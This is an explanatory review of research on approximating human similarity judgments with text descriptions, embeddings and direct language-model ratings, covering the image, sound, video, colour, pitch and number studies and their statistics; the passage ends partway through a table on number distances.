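# Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues on approximating human similarity judgments with language models

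## Similarity judgments and why they are expensive to collect

A similarity judgment is a person's rating of how alike two items are, such as two photographs or two voice recordings. Psychologists use these ratings to work out how people represent the world, and machine-learning researchers use them to train and test models. They are expensive to collect because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. In a series of papers that began in 2022, Ilia Sucholutsky, Raja Marjieh, Thomas Griffiths, Nori Jacoby and others showed that language can replace much of this data. One method compares written descriptions of the items, and another asks a language model to rate each pair directly. On average, the description method came closer to people's ratings than neural networks trained on the images, sounds or videos themselves.

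*Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) had two equal first authors, Marjieh and Sucholutsky. The larger study that followed, *Words are all you need?* (2022), had three, Marjieh, Pol van Rijn and Sucholutsky, and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. Sucholutsky was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton from 2021 to 2024, moved to New York University in September 2024, and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Purdue (Purdue University, *11 New faculty members join Purdue CS*, 2026).

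### What the ratings reveal

Psychologists cannot observe mental representations directly, so they infer them from behaviour. In the ICLR study's sound experiment, participants heard two recordings and rated how similar the speakers' emotions were, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). Each person did this up to 85 times, and five of those trials repeated earlier pairs to check consistency. The researchers averaged several people's ratings of each pair and entered the averages in a similarity matrix, a table of similarity scores for every pair in the set.

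A matrix of several thousand numbers is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling turns it into a map on which similar items lie close together. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, traces the first fully workable version to Torgerson in 1952. That version needed numbers that behave like distances, which is a lot to ask of a rating scale. Roger Shepard, working at Bell Telephone Laboratories from 1960, found that the rank order of the similarities is enough. His program starts with the items as points in a space, compares the order of the distances between them with the order of the similarities, and shifts the points until the most similar pair lies closest together, the next most similar pair next closest, and so on, as nearly as possible. It also looks for the smallest number of dimensions in which the remaining errors are tolerable. In 1964 Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal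 gave the procedure an explicit quantity to minimise, which he called stress. In its raw form it is

stress = Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map, and the d̂ᵢⱼ are the numbers closest to those distances that still respect the order of people's ratings.

Similarity judgments can reveal how people represent colours. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), people ranked the similarity of all pairs of nine colours. Scaling the rankings of people with normal vision produced Newton's colour circle, although the program had no prior information about a circle. When colour-blind participants judged the colours by sight, their circle collapsed along the red–green dimension. But when they ranked the colour *names*, their rankings produced the full circle. They had evidently learned from language some structure that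 they could not see. The totally blind participants, who also ranked the names, fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, so language did not supply all of the structure.

Researchers have used the technique for many other purposes. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues mention studies that map how children's representation of numbers changes as they grow. Researchers can also use the same matrices to compare a person with a machine, since both can supply a similarity score for every pair of items. Their representational alignment is the degree to which they represent the same items in the same way.

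### The cost of rating every pair

A full similarity matrix for N items needs N(N − 1)/2 scores, one for each pair. Twelve items make 66 pairs, which one person can rate in five to ten minutes, according to *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a study of rock photographs. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. For 50,000 images, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues put the number at about 1.25 billion. At the pace of the rock study, rating each of those pairs once would take about 1.6 to 3.2 million hours.

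Each pair also has to be rated more than once, because individual ratings are noisy. For *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2018), Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths gathered six sets of 120 photographs (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) and collected ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in every set. That came to 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers paid two cents for every four pairs, or about $2,100 in total. At the same rate, ten ratings of every pair among 50,000 images would cost more than $60 million.

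Long rating sessions also make the data worse. According to the rock study, raters can tire, and their standard for calling two things similar can drift as they go.

Researchers can avoid some of this work without using language. Participants can arrange a dozen items on a screen, placing similar ones close together, and the distances give all 66 pairwise scores at once. Other methods use earlier answers to choose which comparisons to request. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that classical methods require from about N log N to about N³ judgments, depending on their assumptions, and that they used the full set of pairs as their baseline. For 50,000 images, N log N is under a million (up to a constant factor). The figure of 1.25 billion is for judging every pair, which requires no such assumptions, so the saving from using language is smaller when compared with the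 most efficient classical method.

Still, having people describe items one at a time, in a free-text caption or a few short tags, is hard to beat because the work grows only in proportion to the number of items, N. If ten people describe each item in one design and ten people rate each pair in another, the second design needs (N − 1)/2 times as many responses, which is about 60 times as many for 120 images and 25,000 times as many for 50,000. Writing a caption takes longer than clicking on a scale, so the saving in hours is smaller, but it grows at the same rate.

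### Predicting a rating and scoring the prediction

To get from single items to pairs, a researcher needs a way to compare items by computer. The usual one relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a trained model represents a text, image, sound or video. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the values at one of the later layers commonly serve as the list. Two embeddings from the same model have the same length, so a program can compare them number by number. The measure in most of this work is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths as vectors:

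cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two invented embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in one of them would not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. Repeating the calculation for every pair fills a predicted similarity matrix without any human ratings.

To test a predicted similarity matrix, researchers correlate it with the human one over all pairs. In an invented example with four items, and therefore six pairs, people's average ratings range from 0 to 6 and have a mean of 2. The predictions are cosine similarities with a mean of 0.5.

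| Pair | People | Prediction | People minus mean | Prediction minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, leopard | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Tiger, horse | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Leopard, horse | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiger, chair | 0 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Leopard, chair | 0 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Horse, chair | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The products add up to 2.3. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the people and 0.30 for the prediction. Pearson's r is the first sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two:

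r = 2.3 / √(20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.94

An r of 1 would be a perfect linear match, and an r of 0 would be no linear match. The different scales of the two columns do not affect r. The prediction falls short of 1 mostly because it places the horse and the chair as close together as the tiger and the horse, while people saw a clear difference. Some of the papers instead report R², the square of r, which is the share of the variation in people's ratings that the prediction accounts for. Here it is 0.88. The two measures are easy to confuse, and R² is usually lower. For example, an R² of 0.49 corresponds to an r of 0.70.

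Noise in the human averages limits how high a model's r can go, because no model can predict noise. To estimate this noise, researchers split the participants at random into two halves, build a similarity matrix from each half, and correlate the two. A correlation of 0.60, for example, would understate the quality of the full data, because each half averages over only half as many ratings. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* gives the same reason for applying the standard remedy, the Spearman–Brown correction, which for two halves is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Here it gives 1.20/1.60 = 0.75. This corrected figure, the inter-rater reliability, estimates how well the averages from one full group of participants would correlate with those from another group of the same size.

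Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues treat inter-rater reliability as an approximate upper bound on r, but a model's r can exceed it. The highest correlation that two measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, a rule set out in *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task*. A noise-free prediction has a reliability of 1, so against human data with a reliability of 0.75 it could reach √0.75, or about 0.87. A model whose r equals the inter-rater reliability does as well as a second group of people would, which is impressive, but it may still be possible to improve it.

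### The earlier shortcut through image networks

Peterson and colleagues paid for their 428,400 ratings to find out whether a neural network could have produced them. They took networks that others had trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, ran the six sets of images through them, and recorded the values at the last hidden layer. VGG, the network that did best, produced 4,096 values per image. They standardised the values and used the dot product of two images' values, a close relative of cosine similarity, as the predicted similarity.

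They also tried a correction. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart may give weight to features that hardly matter when people compare chairs, so they let each feature k have its own weight wₖ:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, and a regression that penalizes large weights finds the wₖ that best reproduce human ratings. The R² values for VGG were as follows.

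| Image set | Unweighted | Reweighted, held-out pairs | Reweighted, held-out images | Inter-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The scores in the second column look close to the human ceiling, and they exceed it for furniture and the mixed set, but they come from tests that paired photographs from the training data in new ways. The third column, where no test photograph had appeared in training, is the fairer guide for anyone who wants to add images to a collection. The furniture score there falls from 0.67 to 0.35.

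Reweighting the network's features captured some of the structure in people's similarity judgments. Multidimensional scaling of people's ratings of the animals showed tight clusters. None of these appeared with the unweighted features, but reweighting restored most of them. In a second experiment, 2,880 participants learned to sort new photographs into groups. Groups based on the network's features were easier to learn when they came from the reweighted similarities.

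However, weights learned on one kind of item were nearly useless for another. Weights learned on fruits predicted the animal ratings with an R² of 0.14, far below the network's 0.58 without them. Weights learned on five of the sets together did much better, predicting the sixth with an R² between 0.53 and 0.63. But this approach still requires hundreds of thousands of human ratings and works only for images.

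Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues set out to remove this last limit. They call the image-network approach domain-specific, and they suspected that it misses dimensions of meaning that affect people's judgments. Better networks would not necessarily fix this. When Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues later compared 569 image networks with the same kind of data, a network's accuracy at classifying photographs correlated only weakly (r = 0.26) with how well it matched human similarity judgments, and some very accurate classifiers matched them poorly. For medical images or recordings in a language with few speakers, there may be no strong network to start from, though a person can often still describe what is in the picture or recording.

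## Predicting similarity from descriptions of single items

People probably describe similar pictures in similar words. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues built their 2022 method on this idea. They tested it on the six sets of 120 photographs for which Peterson and colleagues had already collected ratings of every pair, so they could check each prediction against people's ratings.

The researchers used two kinds of text, labels and descriptions. Five of the sets came with a short label for each photograph, such as "red onion", and the researchers wrote the labels for the animal photographs. They also paid 328 people in the United States to describe up to 30 photographs each, which gave about 15 descriptions per photograph. These participants never saw the labels.

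The researchers turned each label into an embedding of 300 numbers with ConceptNet Numberbatch, a word-embedding model that draws on a database of common-sense relations between concepts. They turned each description into an embedding of 768 numbers with BERT, an early language model from Google, and averaged the embeddings of all the descriptions of a photograph. They used the cosine similarity of two photographs' embeddings as the predicted similarity.

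The predictions were poor in this raw form. The average R² was 0.35 for the labels and 0.23 for the descriptions, compared with 0.37 for the image network. A score based only on whether two photographs had the same label reached 0.31.

The researchers therefore learned a weight for each dimension from human ratings, as Peterson and colleagues had done for image networks. To see whether the weights would work on new photographs, they divided each set into six parts, learned the weights on five and tested them on the sixth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. The R² values on these held-out photographs were as follows.

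| Image set | Labels | Descriptions | Both | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The later papers report r instead. An R² of 0.66 corresponds to an r of about 0.81, and 0.46 to about 0.68.

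Text predicted similarity better than the image network did, but mostly because of the labels. The free descriptions alone, which anyone studying a new set of items would have to collect, did slightly worse than the network, even though the researchers picked whichever BERT layer fitted best. They suggest that averaging many descriptions may have blurred together different aspects of a picture. The method also still needed human similarity ratings of pairs to learn its weights, although it was meant to replace such ratings.

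### Captions, tags and 611 networks

The ICLR study dealt with both problems. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues used better text models, and their main measure was plain cosine similarity, which has no weights to learn. Besides photographs of animals, furniture and vegetables, they used 1,000 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in different emotional tones, and 1,000 short video clips of activities such as cooking and swimming. For 100 of the recordings and 100 of the clips, they collected human ratings of all 4,950 pairs in each set, with four or five ratings per pair. In all, 1,492 people took part.

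Participants wrote captions of at least five words for each item. The researchers embedded each caption with SimCSE, a language model trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and averaged the embeddings for each item. They also tried joining an item's captions into one paragraph before embedding it, but this did not reliably help.

For the tags they devised STEP-Tag, in which each participant works on what earlier participants left behind:

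1. The first person to see an item types at least one tag for it.
2. The next person rates each existing tag from one to five stars, or flags it as irrelevant, and can add tags that are missing.
3. The updated list goes to another person, for at least ten rounds.
4. Collection stops once at least two tags have three or more ratings each and an average of three stars, or after 20 rounds in any case.

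Participants earned a cent for each new tag that others did not flag, and the program removed people whose tags others repeatedly flagged. For the videos, the later rounds raised the correlation between tag-based similarity scores and human judgments from r = 0.44 with first-round tags alone to r = 0.74 with the final tags.

There are several ways to turn two lists of tags into one number. The simplest is to average the tags' embeddings and take the cosine similarity of the averages. Another is to count the tags that two items share, treating near-synonyms as the same tag. The paper's example uses letters, but words make it easier to follow. Suppose one clip has the tags *running*, *grass*, *jogging* and *dog*, and another has *running*, *grass*, *football* and *crowd*. Suppose also that the embeddings of *running* and *jogging* have a cosine similarity of 0.8, above the method's threshold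 of 0.7, and that no other two different tags pass it. Three of the first clip's tags then have a match in the second clip (*running*, *grass* and *jogging*), and two of the second clip's tags have a match in the first. The method takes the smaller number, 2, as the count of shared tags. For the total it adds the lengths of both lists and subtracts the larger number of matches:

similarity = min(3, 2) / (4 + 4 − max(3, 2)) = 2/5

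If only exact matches counted, the clips would share two of six distinct tags, for a similarity of 1/3. Treating jogging as a kind of running raises that score slightly.

The researchers also tried methods that need no trained model at all. One of them, tf-idf, represents an item by the words in its captions and gives each word a weight, in its standard form

weight = (times the word occurs in the item's captions) × log(N / number of items whose captions contain it)

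In a set of 120 animals, a word that occurs in every animal's captions gets a weight of zero, because log(120/120) = 0. A word like "striped" that occurs for only six animals gets log(120/6), or about 3, each time someone uses it. The predicted similarity of two animals is the cosine similarity of their lists of weights. This method is useful for languages without a good text model.

For comparison, the researchers ran 611 pretrained networks on the items themselves: 569 for images, 36 for sound and 6 for video. Finally, they tried stacking, which joins the embedding of an item's captions to a perceptual network's embedding of the item. Because the two embeddings have different scales, they first standardised every dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

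### Which predictions came closest

Stacking gave the best predictions for images, sounds and videos. Text alone generally came second and the perceptual networks last, but the size of the gap varied.

For the videos, tags reached a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best of the six networks, and both tags and captions came very close to the inter-rater reliability. For emotional speech, captions again did best. The best audio network reached 0.51, which is weak, since the difference in loudness between two recordings alone correlated with people's judgments at 0.43.

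Text had no such lead on the photographs. Captions only matched Swin, the best type of image network, which averaged 0.65 over the three sets. Simple tf-idf on the captions ranked just behind Swin. Stacking still improved on both captions and image networks, which suggests that they pick up different parts of what people see. The 2022 study offered a hypothesis about this difference for later work, based on the pairs where text and image networks disagreed most. People seemed to go by visible features when the objects were unfamiliar and to ignore those features when they knew what the objects were.

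Stacking the embeddings of two good models trained separately worked better than using CLIP, a single model trained on pictures and text together. CLIP, made by OpenAI, places images and captions in a common space. It reached 0.50 with its image embeddings, 0.55 with its text embeddings and 0.59 with the two combined, which was still below the score for Swin, a model that uses no text.

An earlier version of the paper included another experiment on sound, with 331 more participants. Some of them rated how similar the speakers' *voices* were in the same 100 recordings, irrespective of emotion. Their similarity matrix correlated with the matrix for emotion at only 0.33. This is a problem for audio networks, because a network gives each recording the same embedding whichever kind of similarity the researcher is studying. No network scored above 0.45 on voice similarity, while a set of 88 standard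 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, scored 0.49. Researchers can instead ask people for captions that describe the voice and leave out the emotion, and similarity scores from those captions reached the inter-rater reliability.

Text had a much smaller advantage in a later comparison on videos of social situations. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), the best of 22 text models, working from captions, had an R² of 0.134 with human similarity judgments. The best pretrained video network had 0.124, and the ceiling was 0.213. The order is the same as in the ICLR study, but the small margin might be partly due to choosing the best from 22 text models and only a dozen video networks.

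### The saving for a thousand clips

A full similarity matrix for 1,000 clips requires about 2.5 million ratings at five ratings per pair. Collecting ten captions per clip requires 10,000 responses, about 250 times fewer.

The saving in working time is smaller. In a session of less than half an hour, a participant could write up to 50 captions or give up to 85 ratings, so a caption took at most about 36 seconds on average and a rating at most about 21. At 85 ratings or 50 captions per session, the ratings would take about 29,400 sessions and the captions 200. Participants earned about $3.50 each on average, so the ratings would cost roughly $100,000 and the captions $700.

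For 1,000 clips, captions may save little compared with the most efficient classical methods, since N log N is also about 10,000, up to a constant factor.

Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues collected captions and tags for all 1,000 clips and all 1,000 recordings, and published the predicted similarity matrices. But they had human ratings for only 100 items of each kind, so the accuracy of the full matrices is extrapolated from those. In the abstract of the published version, they report releasing 206,339 human judgments in total, including the text.

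### Machine-written captions

Having a machine write the captions would save more human work. The ICLR study tried this, but it failed, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with human judgments. Having the language model GPT-3 rate pairs directly from their tags worked better, with a correlation of 0.62.

Reweighting, which the 2022 study had relied on, was also unreliable. It often improved predictions from captions but did not consistently improve predictions from perceptual networks. On the videos, it raised the captions' performance above the inter-rater reliability, which the researchers attributed partly to overfitting and partly to inter-rater reliability being only an approximate ceiling.

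Captioning models have since improved a great deal, and the early failure no longer seems to hold for photographs. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) had five open-source vision-language models describe photographs of everyday scenes. They compared these descriptions with human captions from MS COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, by testing how well each matched the way eight people had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. All five models' captions matched the arrangements better than the human captions did. The best ones, when embedded by a recent text model, also matched them better than every image network in the comparison, and one combination came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling.

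However, the human captions were at a disadvantage because Bavaresco and colleagues used only one per photograph, picked at random, while the ICLR study averaged about ten. In a separate part of their study, on predicting brain activity, averaging five human captions was enough to match a single machine caption. The human captions were also short, at about 11 words, while three of the five models wrote around 30. So one good machine caption probably beats one hurried human caption, but nobody has shown that it beats ten or fifteen careful ones. The photographs also differ from those in the ICLR study, and the result is not evidence about sound or video.

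Text models trained to embed the meaning of a sentence did better than models trained to predict the next word, including the much newer Llama 3.1. Anyone repeating the 2022 study now with a sentence-embedding model could probably improve on BERT's 0.46 using the same descriptions.

### How much a description preserves

All these methods assume that a description keeps the information people use to judge similarity. When a prediction is inaccurate, it is hard to tell whether the caption left something out or the embedding failed to represent what the caption contained. One way to find out is to have people judge how similar the captions are.

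*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity judgments of scenes and their captions from 63 participants. In two sessions at least a week apart, participants arranged either 100 photographs of scenes or a one-sentence caption for each scene, placing similar items close together on a screen. The two similarity matrices, averaged across participants, had a rank correlation of 0.781. The overlap was also significant in the first sessions alone, when participants had seen only the photographs or only the captions, so it cannot simply be due to participants remembering one arrangement while making the other.

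This is good evidence that a single sentence preserves most of what people agree on when they compare scenes, though the choice of scenes probably helped. The image set's creators chose the 100 photographs to cover as wide a range of *caption* meanings as possible. The differences between such pictures are easy to put into words, so 100 photographs of chairs would be a harder test.

The high correlation also depends on averaging across people. When Simkova and colleagues compared one person's arrangement of the photographs with one person's arrangement of the captions, the correlation averaged only 0.161. People also agreed with each other less about the captions than about the photographs, perhaps because each reader has to imagine the rest of the scene. Descriptions can therefore reasonably stand in for a group's average judgment, but this result gives little reason to use them to predict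 an individual's.

Disagreement between people is an even bigger issue in a benchmark that compares embedding models with human judgments. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 volunteers two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more similar. The items were words, images or a mixture. They then checked whether the same pair had the higher cosine similarity in each of 12 embedding models. Models that embed only text agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Models that embed both text and images agreed with people 52% to 57% of the time overall.

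The people barely agreed with each other, which weakens this result as evidence against methods that rely on cosine similarity. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, the two made the same choice 53% of the time. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.056 for these, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar measure gave 0.077 for comparisons with three answers. Most of these comparisons probably mixed words with images, since the word-only and image-only ones had nine or ten answers each on average. Where more than ten people answered, the typical split was equivalent to about 72 to 28, so even a model that always gave the majority answer would match only about 72% of individual answers.

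The likely reason is that the researchers paired the words at random. Most pairs have little in common, and there is often no good answer to which of two unrelated pairs is more similar. An ordinary similarity matrix includes items that are much easier to rank, such as tiger, leopard and chair. The benchmark shows that embeddings are a poor guide to fine distinctions among unrelated things, but people don't agree on those distinctions either, so the result is weak evidence against the embeddings.

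The researchers behind the description method acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other languages and cultures, because all their text was in English and all their participants lived in the United States. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues also warn that descriptions carry people's biases, including those about race and gender, and that a system trained on the resulting similarity scores could amplify them. Some things are also hard to put into words. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of musical chords, which a trained musician can describe in detail, while a novice may hear the differences but lack the words for them.

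## Asking language models to judge colours, sounds and tastes

A language model can also skip the embeddings and rate the similarity of a pair directly, as GPT-3 did from the tags of photographs in the trial by Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues. This lets the prompt present an item in any form the model can read, such as a frequency for a tone or a code for a colour. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues used direct ratings to study how much of human perception can be recovered from text. According to the 2023 preprint, Sucholutsky ran the experiments on the language models, and Marjieh and van Rijn ran those on people.

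### The colour prompt

The colour ratings came from a 1954 experiment in which people judged the similarity of 14 colours. The researchers converted the wavelength of each colour into a hex code, the notation that web pages use for amounts of red, green and blue. In #FF0000, for example, red is at its maximum and green and blue are zero.

The prompt had four parts:

1. A sentence explaining that people had described pairs of colours using their hex codes.
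2. A question asking how similar the colours in each pair were, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar).
3. Three worked examples with real human ratings.
4. The pair to be rated, with the rating left blank.

These were the worked examples:

| First colour | Second colour | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 (red-orange) | #ff9b00 (orange) | 0.76 |
| #b3ff00 (lime) | #00ff61 (green) | 0.45 |
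| #FF0000 (red) | #00b2ff (sky blue) | 0.02 |

The researchers collected ten answers for each pair from each model and averaged them. Every prompt used the same three examples, so the prompts revealed only 3 of the 91 human scores used in the test.

Prompts for the other kinds of sensation had the same structure. For loudness and taste, however, the human data were not ratings. They recorded how often people mistook one item for another, and the researchers converted these confusions into similarity scores:

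similarity = √(pₓᵧ pᵧₓ / (pₓₓ pᵧᵧ))

Here pₓᵧ is the probability that people mistake x for y, and pₓₓ is the probability that they identify x correctly. If people recognise each of two flavours 60% of the time and mistake it for the other 30% of the time, the similarity is √(0.3 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.6)) = 0.5.

### How well the ratings matched

The study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best correlation for each kind of sensation was as follows.

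| Sensation | Items | Pairs | How the prompt gave the items | Best model | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 | 300 | Frequency in hertz | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 | 28 | Decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 | 91 | Hex code | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 | 120 | Phonetic symbol | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 | 45 | Name of flavour | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 | 66 | Name of instrument | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

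The researchers collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so these could not have been in the models' training data. This also let them calculate the inter-rater reliability, which was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "on par with human performance" because its correlations of 0.92 and 0.57 are close to these figures. GPT-4 predicted the average ratings almost as well as a second group of participants would have.

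GPT-4 appeared to beat the human benchmark in the preprint because the reliabilities there were only 0.90 and 0.46. The Spearman–Brown correction turns these into exactly 0.95 and 0.63, so the preprint had evidently left it out. Predictions for the consonants could still improve, since a noise-free prediction could reach √0.63, or about 0.79. The study gives no reliability for the other four kinds of sensation, so it is hard to tell how much of the weak result for timbre is due to noise in the human data.

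The narrow confidence intervals (0.84 to 0.85 for colour) only measure how much the result varies with the model's ten answers. The researchers did not resample the people or the items. With 14 colours or 8 tones, a different selection could easily change the correlation by much more than 0.01.

Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour circle, after the researchers had added intermediate colours to bring the total to 23. The same method turned GPT-3's pitch ratings into a spiral that made one full turn per octave. Notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, sound especially alike to Western listeners, and the models' ratings rose at that interval, as people's did. The researchers had first averaged the ratings of all pairs separated by the same interval, so the spiral is tidier than the raw data.

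GPT-4's explanations of its ratings fit these maps. It used the word "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants and mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 pitch comparisons with a frequency ratio of 2:1. Both are textbook concepts, so GPT-4 may have been applying phonetics and music theory it had learned from text rather than judging the sounds as a listener would.

### Do the scores set a lower bound?

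Marjieh and colleagues argue that the correlations set a lower bound on how much information about perception text contains. If a model has learned only from text, whatever it predicts correctly about perception must have been recoverable from text, and a better model might recover more.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but the researchers attribute its improvement to richer training on text. They argue that images should have helped most with colour, yet GPT-4's lead over the average of the other two models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants.

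But the argument doesn't really depend on GPT-4, the model trained on images. The two older models average about 0.69 on colour and 0.76 on pitch, and GPT-3.5 had the best scores for loudness, taste and timbre. Their scores alone still give a substantial lower bound.

I think the bigger problem is the form of the prompts.

The three highest correlations are all for items given as numbers or numeric codes, and the three lowest are for items given as names or phonetic symbols. The eight tones in the loudness test run from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so subtracting one number from the other is enough to rank the pairs roughly by similarity. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that text contains much information about how loudness sounds.

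The researchers ran several controls with GPT-4 that partly address this.

| Input | r |
|---|---|
| Colours as hex codes (original) | 0.84 |
| Colours as names | 0.79 |
| Colours as images | 0.77 |
| Colours as people's word associations | 0.53 |
| Pitch as exact frequencies (original) | 0.92 |
| Pitch as slightly altered frequencies | 0.95 |

For the second row, the researchers replaced each hex code with a close colour name, such as "electric ultramarine" or "bitter lime". The small drop shows that GPT-4 did not need to do arithmetic on the codes it was given, although it might have recalled the codes for the names.

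In the image test, GPT-4 saw the two colours side by side. It did no better than in the text versions, which suggests that text was enough for this task. But the comparison favoured text, because the image prompt had no worked examples and the researchers could collect only one answer per pair.

Seventeen people in the UK used STEP-Tag to tag the colours with word associations, and GPT-4 rated the lists of tags. The correlation was lower but still clear, which suggests that indirect associations contain some of the information.

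The pitch control tested whether GPT-4 was looking up frequencies in memorised tables of musical notes. The researchers shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone, so they no longer matched any standard note, and the correlation did not fall. This makes simple lookup unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have used the ratio of the two frequencies, since a ratio close to 2:1 is easy to recognise.

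The evidence for the lower bound is therefore strongest for colour, where colour names alone worked nearly as well as colour codes. None of these controls deals with loudness.

### Naming colours in English and Russian

The same study tested whether the language of the prompt changes how a model divides up colours. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). In the study, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, and the models did the same task with the colours given as hex codes.

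They compared the resulting colour maps with the adjusted Rand index. This takes every pair of colours and checks whether two maps agree on putting them in the same category or in different ones. It then corrects the share of agreements for chance:

adjusted index = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Identical maps score 1, and random ones score about 0.

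| Compared with people's colour maps | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

An earlier laboratory experiment with English speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75 against the new English data, so GPT-4 clearly agreed with people less than another group of people did. It also overused some names. "Turquoise" was its most frequent choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

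GPT-4 reproduced the Russian distinction between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). In its colour map, *siniy* was the most common name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 in people's map. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, made a similar distinction, so a model can learn it without images.

In the preprint, Sucholutsky and colleagues took this as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. In the published version, they also allow that the two languages might attach different names to the same underlying representation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because colour names can differ between languages even when the colours are perceived the same way.

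GPT-4 got worse at naming colours when the researchers replaced the hex codes with CIELAB or CIELUV coordinates, two other standard ways of specifying colours. Its similarity ratings had held up under the same change. The researchers suggest that the model learned to name colours largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. Its naming ability therefore seems to depend on hex notation.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

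Notation matters even more when the items are numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), with Griffiths and Sucholutsky as joint senior authors, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, with no worked examples in the prompt. Rating all million ordered pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $160. Per rating, that was roughly a thirtieth of what Peterson and colleagues had paid people. At the same price, the 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 items would still cost about $200,000.

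The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The Levenshtein distance treats numbers as strings and counts the characters that have to be changed, added or deleted to turn one into the other. The other measure treats them as quantities, and reflects people's tendency to distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers this is essentially 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The two measures can disagree about which number is closer to 785:

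| Pair | Levenshtein distance | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.008 |

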